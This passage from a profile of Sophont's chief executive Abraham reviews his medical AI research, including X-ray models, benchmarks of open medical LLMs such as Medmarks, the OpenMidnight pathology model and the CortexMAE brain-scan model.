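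A program for classifying X-rays improved by 5% when the team trained it on real and synthetic images together, and by 3% when they trained it on a larger set of synthetic images alone. These modest gains suggest that the synthetic images contained useful medical information. Other researchers have since built on RoentGen. *RoentMod*, for instance, adds signs of disease to real X-rays to test whether irrelevant findings mislead diagnostic software. Abraham is seventh of RoentGen's ten authors.

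The other project, CheXagent, interprets X-rays instead of generating them. *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Chen, Varma et al., 2024) combined 32 public datasets into 8.5 million training examples covering 35 tasks, such as answering questions about an image or drafting a report. CheXagent outperformed other general and medical models on most of the team's tests, but it was still far from reliable. When asked to choose which of four findings an X-ray showed, it was right 57% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset.

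Eight radiologists also tried CheXagent in a simulation of their normal work, in which a trainee drafts a report and a senior radiologist corrects it. Trainees who started from CheXagent's drafts finished 36% faster than those who wrote from scratch. Senior radiologists took about as long to correct CheXagent's drafts as to correct a trainee's. The result is promising because the study measured time spent on a real task, but eight radiologists are too few to show how the system would perform across many hospitals. Abraham is sixteenth of 23 authors, which suggests a supporting role.

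### Testing open language models

Abraham played a more direct part in *Evaluating the Medical Knowledge of Open LLMs*, a study he wrote with Adams in January 2024. Google had introduced Med-PaLM, a language model adapted for medicine, in late 2022 but had not released its weights. Abraham and Adams asked whether models that anyone could download had caught up.

They tested 22 models on nine sets of multiple-choice questions, including some from US medical licensing exams and Indian medical entrance exams. For most sets, their software took the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. They added the tests to a widely used open evaluation library so that others could repeat the work.

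The best open model, Qwen-72b, beat Med-PaLM on every set except the US licensing questions, although it was not trained specifically for medicine. It scored below GPT-4 and Google's newer Med-PaLM 2. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the open models, because Abraham and Adams tested them with simple prompts, while the published scores for the closed models relied on elaborate prompts.

Qwen-72b also beat Meditron-70b, an open model made by training Llama 2 further on medical texts. Llama 2 was a weaker general model, so the result did not show that medical training was useless. Abraham and Adams suggested giving medical training to the strongest general models.

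They also checked whether four of the leading models had seen the test questions during training, which would inflate their scores. Two of their five methods suggested that Yi-34b might have, but others found no evidence, and they called the results inconclusive. They left out the questions with free-text answers, which experts would have had to mark, so the study measured exam knowledge, which is only part of what a doctor needs. MedARC's later test suite, *Medmarks*, adds medical calculations and open-ended clinical reasoning.

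## Sophont and his present role

Abraham and Scotti incorporated Sophont on 2 February 2025, with Abraham as chief executive and Scotti as chief technology officer. Connor Lane and Daniel Kaplan became the first employees that June, according to MedARC's timeline, and Benjamin Warner joined in September to lead research on medical reasoning. Each of these three hires was later first author of one of the company's main publications.

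In September 2025 the company announced that it had raised $9.22 million. The total includes a pre-seed round, according to Sophont's *Multimodal foundation models for healthcare*. Kindred Ventures led the seed round (Chowdhry, 2025, *Sophont*). The other investors included Upfront Ventures, Delphi Ventures and Jeff Dean, the Google researcher who already followed Abraham on X.

Sophont also took ownership of MedARC and relaunched it as the company's open research community. Volunteers still work on projects through the public Discord server, now alongside Sophont's employees. In June 2026, Sophont said that MedARC had more than 4,000 members and was the largest community of its kind.

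The company's website still listed Abraham as chief executive that month. It also listed Hassan Muhammad, who had worked on AI at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, as head of applied research. On 20 October, Sophont (2026) announced its newest model, Holon-S1, which predicts gene activity from pathology slides.

### The case for joining models

Most medical AI models handle one kind of data. A pathology model takes slides, a radiology model takes scans and a language model takes written notes, but a doctor choosing a cancer treatment considers all three together. Abraham argues that developers should combine specialised models into one that covers the whole patient, and do so openly. Sophont's website shows eight kinds of input, including lab results, heart signals, genes and medications. The finished model would predict how a patient's health will change and which treatments would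 help.

The company plans to use a method called late fusion. Developers first train a separate model for each kind of data. Each model turns its input into an embedding, the kind of number list that MindEye predicts from brain scans. A further network *h* then takes the embeddings *e* and makes a prediction *ŷ* about the patient:

$$\hat{y}=h\big(e_{\text{slide}},\,e_{\text{scan}},\,e_{\text{notes}}\big)$$

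The alternative, early fusion, feeds all the raw data into a single network. Late fusion suits a small company because each specialised model can learn from whatever data its field has, even if no patient appears in two datasets. Developers can also replace one part without retraining the rest. But *h* receives only the embeddings, so if the pathology model discards a detail that matters only in combination with a blood test, *h* cannot recover it.

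Late fusion needs fewer matched patient records, but it still needs some, because *h* has to learn from patients with several kinds of data. Hospitals have such records but seldom publish them. Even at the Mayo Clinic, one of the largest American hospital systems, staff told TechTarget that data availability was a significant challenge in building foundation models.

Sophont's rivals have far more money and data. Ortet, a health AI laboratory under the researcher Kyunghyun Cho, launched with a $500 million commitment (Pennic, 2026, *Ortet Launches with $500M from Thoreau to Build Frontier AI Lab*). That is about 54 times what Sophont had raised a year earlier. Other rivals have already combined several kinds of data. In May 2026, Bioptimus (2026) introduced M-Optimus-1, which uses three kinds, including pathology slides and gene activity. Vorontsov, Shaikovski and colleagues (2026) trained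 a model on 2.3 million slides together with text in *End-to-end multimodal pathology foundation model with clinical dialogue*.

Sophont cannot compete with these groups on scale, so it needs good methods and public data to make up the difference. Its first pathology model tested whether this approach could work.

### OpenMidnight

In November 2025, Sophont released OpenMidnight, an open replication of Kaiko.AI's pathology foundation model Midnight. Karasikov, van Doorn and colleagues (2025) had presented Midnight in *Training state-of-the-art pathology foundation models with orders of magnitude less data*. The model interested Sophont because it was trained on 12,000 public slides but had performed nearly as well as others trained on hundreds of thousands or even millions.

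A scanned slide is too large for a neural network to process whole, so training uses small, unlabelled square patches. The training method, Meta's DINOv2, uses two versions of the same network, a student and a teacher. Each receives a differently cropped or recoloured view of a patch, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. Because the two views show the same tissue with different framing and shades of dye, the network learns to respond to the tissue.

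In simplified form, the student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_k t_k\log s_k$$

where *tₖ* and *sₖ* are the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to category *k*. The categories have no names and emerge during training. If the teacher gives three categories 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.89. A perfect match would lower it to 0.80, and a student that reversed the teacher's probabilities would score 1.97.

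Sophont mostly followed Kaiko's training method. It weakened some of the changes to the images because they looked too strong, and it cut the slides into patches before training instead of during it. It started from a network with 1.1 billion weights that Meta had trained on ordinary images. The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and covered 32 types of cancer.

Training took eight GPUs about 83 hours. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that is roughly $1,600, the figure in the title of Sophont's *How to Train a State-of-the-Art Pathology Foundation Model with $1.6k*. The figure covers only one training run, not Meta's original training, earlier experiments or salaries. Abraham had given similar warnings about DeepSeek's training cost. Even so, Sophont estimates that Midnight's training used 16 times as many GPU-hours as this run.

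The table gives average scores on 13 tests, such as classifying tumours and outlining nuclei. The last column averages the same published scores without Cam16, a test concerning the spread of breast cancer to lymph nodes.

| Model | Training slides | Average | Average without Cam16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMidnight | 12,000 | 0.775 | 0.761 |
| Midnight, best version | 92,000 | 0.774 | 0.770 |
| UNI-2 | 350,000 | 0.773 | 0.765 |
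| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.766 | 0.758 |
| Midnight, public slides only | 12,000 | 0.760 | 0.753 |

Sophont's claim that OpenMidnight has the best average score is true, but it depends on Cam16, where OpenMidnight scored 0.946 and the next best model scored 0.868. Without that test, OpenMidnight falls to third. It beats the version of Midnight that used the same 12,000 slides with or without Cam16, which is a more informative comparison. The evidence is much stronger for Sophont's broader claim that a small public dataset can support a competitive model.

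Sophont also questioned the tests. On one, networks that had not been trained on pathology slides could beat every pathology model. Scores did not rise reliably with more data or computing power, which might mean that scale matters little in pathology or that the tests are too crude to show its benefits. The company added that the most clinically relevant datasets are private.

*OpenPath*, a paper on a rival pathology model, compared seven models on predicting gene activity in liver cancer samples from a Korean hospital, which none of the public models had trained on. OpenMidnight came third with a correlation of 0.300, behind OpenPath at 0.323 and UNI-2 at 0.301. This result is stronger evidence than OpenMidnight's small lead in Sophont's own table, because OpenPath's developers had no reason to favor OpenMidnight.

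Anyone may use and adapt OpenMidnight under its licence. On its *OpenMidnight* page, however, Sophont asks people to register with an institutional email address before downloading the weights, and it rules out using the model to diagnose or treat real patients.

In May 2026 volunteers were still working on a successor, *Path-FM-DINOv3*, which is meant to process more of each slide at once. The following month the MedARC community launched *nanopath*, an open challenge to train and test the best small pathology model in about an hour on a single GPU. MedARC intends to repeat the most successful recipes at larger scale.

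### Medmarks

Language models pose a harder problem for Abraham's argument, because general-purpose models already contain a great deal of medical knowledge. *Medmarks*, which MedARC and Sophont released in full in May 2026, provides evidence on both sides. Warner is its first author and Abraham its last. It revisits the question that Abraham and Adams asked in 2024, expanding it to 30 benchmarks and 61 models.

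Software can check the answers on nineteen of the benchmarks, such as those with exam questions or medical calculations. Two language models from different companies judge the answers on most of the open-ended benchmarks. An overall score, the weighted mean win rate, combines the benchmark results by comparing the tested models with one another.

General-purpose models ranked first on both the checkable and the open-ended benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the checkable benchmarks with 0.663, and the best medical model, Baichuan M3, was eighth with 0.598. On the open-ended benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 took the top two places and Baichuan M3 came third, ahead of Gemini. A smaller OpenAI model was a judge on almost all of the open-ended benchmarks, which creates a risk of favouritism that the second judge reduces but does not remove. The ranking is also dated, as its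 leading models come from late 2025.

A fairer test of medical training is to compare each medical model with a related general one. These are the scores on the checkable benchmarks:

| Medical model | Score | General model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 0.378 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.502 | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 |
| Baichuan M2 | 0.552 | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.500 |
| Baichuan M3 | 0.598 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 |

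Medical training helped in the first two pairs. Baichuan M2 also beat its general counterpart, Qwen 2.5, but only Baichuan M2 had been trained to reason step by step, so the gain may have little to do with medicine. Baichuan M3 scored slightly lower than Qwen3 here but clearly higher on the open-ended benchmarks (0.568 versus 0.516). *Medmarks* gives two conflicting sets of scores for another medical model, AntAngelMed, one showing a gain of 0.035 and the other 0.002.

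Medical training therefore seems useful, but the strongest general models in this comparison had not received it. Warner, Abraham and their colleagues expect that it would improve those models further, much as Abraham and Adams had suggested two years earlier. If they are right, the companies that own the models are well placed to do this training themselves. In April 2026 OpenAI cited an earlier version of Medmarks when it announced ChatGPT for Clinicians.

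Open models were also expensive to run. GLM 4.7, the best of them on the checkable benchmarks, produced more than five times as much text per question as GPT-5.2 and still scored slightly lower. The team estimated that it cost more to run than the cheapest leading commercial models. Abraham has since worked on a related problem with Maxime Griot and Scotti. Their June 2026 paper, *Compress-Distill*, is about shortening a model's written reasoning before another model learns from it.

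The team also shuffled the order of the multiple-choice answers. On one small benchmark, Grok 4's score varied by 0.11 when the order changed, compared with 0.02 when the team repeated the questions in the same order. A model can therefore score well and still have a weakness that matters in practice, because a doctor's opinion should not depend on which option comes first.

Medmarks covers only text, consists mostly of single questions and does little to test safety or fairness. On its tests, a version of Qwen3 that also accepts images scored lower than the text-only version. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that adding a new kind of data can harm what a model already does well. Late fusion might avoid this, because developers can leave the language model unchanged.

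Eight of the benchmarks come with training questions, so developers can also use them for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method Abraham had explained in his DeepSeek post. The team tried this on one small model but left a full study for later.

### Foundation models for brain scans

MindEye had used fMRI to identify pictures. In *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps*, Lane, Tripathy and colleagues (2025) asked whether a single foundation model could learn general patterns of brain activity and then be used for many purposes. Abraham is second to last of the 18 authors, before Scotti. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper in May 2026.

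To train their model, CortexMAE, the team flattened the folded surface of the brain into a two-dimensional map, which turned each scan into a video of changing activity. They hid 90% of each 16-second clip and trained the model to predict the missing parts. The training data consisted of about 2,100 hours of scans from 980 young adults.

Flat maps are a compromise between two formats used by earlier models. Many of those models averaged brain activity over a few hundred regions, which takes little computing but loses detail. Others used the full three-dimensional scan, which keeps everything but takes more computing. The team trained versions of CortexMAE on all three formats, and the default flat-map version needed 28 hours on one GPU.

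CortexMAE did best at recognising what people were doing or seeing. Given a short clip of brain activity from someone new, it identified which of 21 conditions the person was in, such as listening to a story or tapping a finger, 98.9% of the time. A simple baseline, which records how strongly activity in pairs of brain regions rises and falls together, scored 82.4%. At identifying which of 24 kinds of object a person was looking at, CortexMAE scored 31.0% and the baseline 7.4%, although this test used only one new person.

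The flat-map model did not reliably beat the baseline at diagnosis. On tests for autism, ADHD, Alzheimer's disease and Parkinson's disease, it scored between 59% and 62%, while the baseline scored between 57% and 60% and guessing would give 50%. None of the six earlier foundation models that the team tested reliably beat the baseline either. Each test group had only 41 to 124 people, so the tests could have missed a modest advantage. This is still the most discouraging result in Sophont's published research, because the company wants to predict patients' health. Lane and colleagues reported it plainly in the abstract.

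More data may not help quickly. On new people from the same dataset, the prediction error *L* fell with the amount of training data *D* roughly as

$$L(D)\propto D^{-0.01}$$

At that rate, ten times as much data cuts the error by about 2%. In a classic study of language models, the corresponding exponent was about −0.1, which would cut the error by about 20%. Improvement was even slower on scans from a different dataset, and making the network larger stopped helping at 37 million weights. Lane and colleagues suggest that variety in the data may matter as well as quantity.

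Scotti has also continued the MindEye work, without Abraham as an author. In *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI*, Iyer, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller version of MindEye2 while their only participant, the first author, was in the scanner. At its fastest setting, the model picked the right photograph out of 50 in 36% of cases, compared with 76% for a full analysis afterwards.

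### From open models to a product

Sophont has delivered more of its open research than of its commercial plans. OpenMidnight, CortexMAE and the Medmarks tests are all public. According to Chowdhry, the company planned in September 2025 to let medical technology and drug companies use its models through an online service by the end of that year. In June 2026, Sophont still described its first commercial product as "in active development" with clinical and drug industry partners.

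The combined model is still a plan. MedARC's timeline, which runs to July 2026, lists separate models for pathology and brain scans, but no model that combines them and no medical language model. The two released models would also be an odd pair to combine first, since few cancer patients have an fMRI scan.

Holon-S1 is the most likely candidate for the promised product. Sophont describes it as a model that predicts where particular genes and biological pathways are active in a tumour, across many types of cancer. Laboratories can measure this directly with spatial transcriptomics, but the technique is expensive and difficult. Almost every cancer patient already has a stained slide, so a reliable prediction from the slide would be valuable to drug companies and eventually to doctors. The model links two kinds of data but takes only one as input, so it is not the joined model Abraham has argued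 for.

Sophont has competition here too. Microsoft's *GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash* includes a model that predicts the location of proteins from the same kind of slide. *Predicting spatial transcriptomics from histology images* (Antanaviciute, 2026) reviews more than 40 models that predict gene activity. The models were already useful in research, such as the search for biological signs of disease, but most were not robust and worked less well on unfamiliar data. Differences in training data and testing also made them hard to compare.

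A predicted gene map can look convincing when it is wrong, as can the virtual stains from Abraham's doctoral research, but a laboratory can check the map point by point by running spatial transcriptomics on the same sample. The most useful evidence for Holon-S1 would be such a check on tumours from hospitals that supplied none of its training data.
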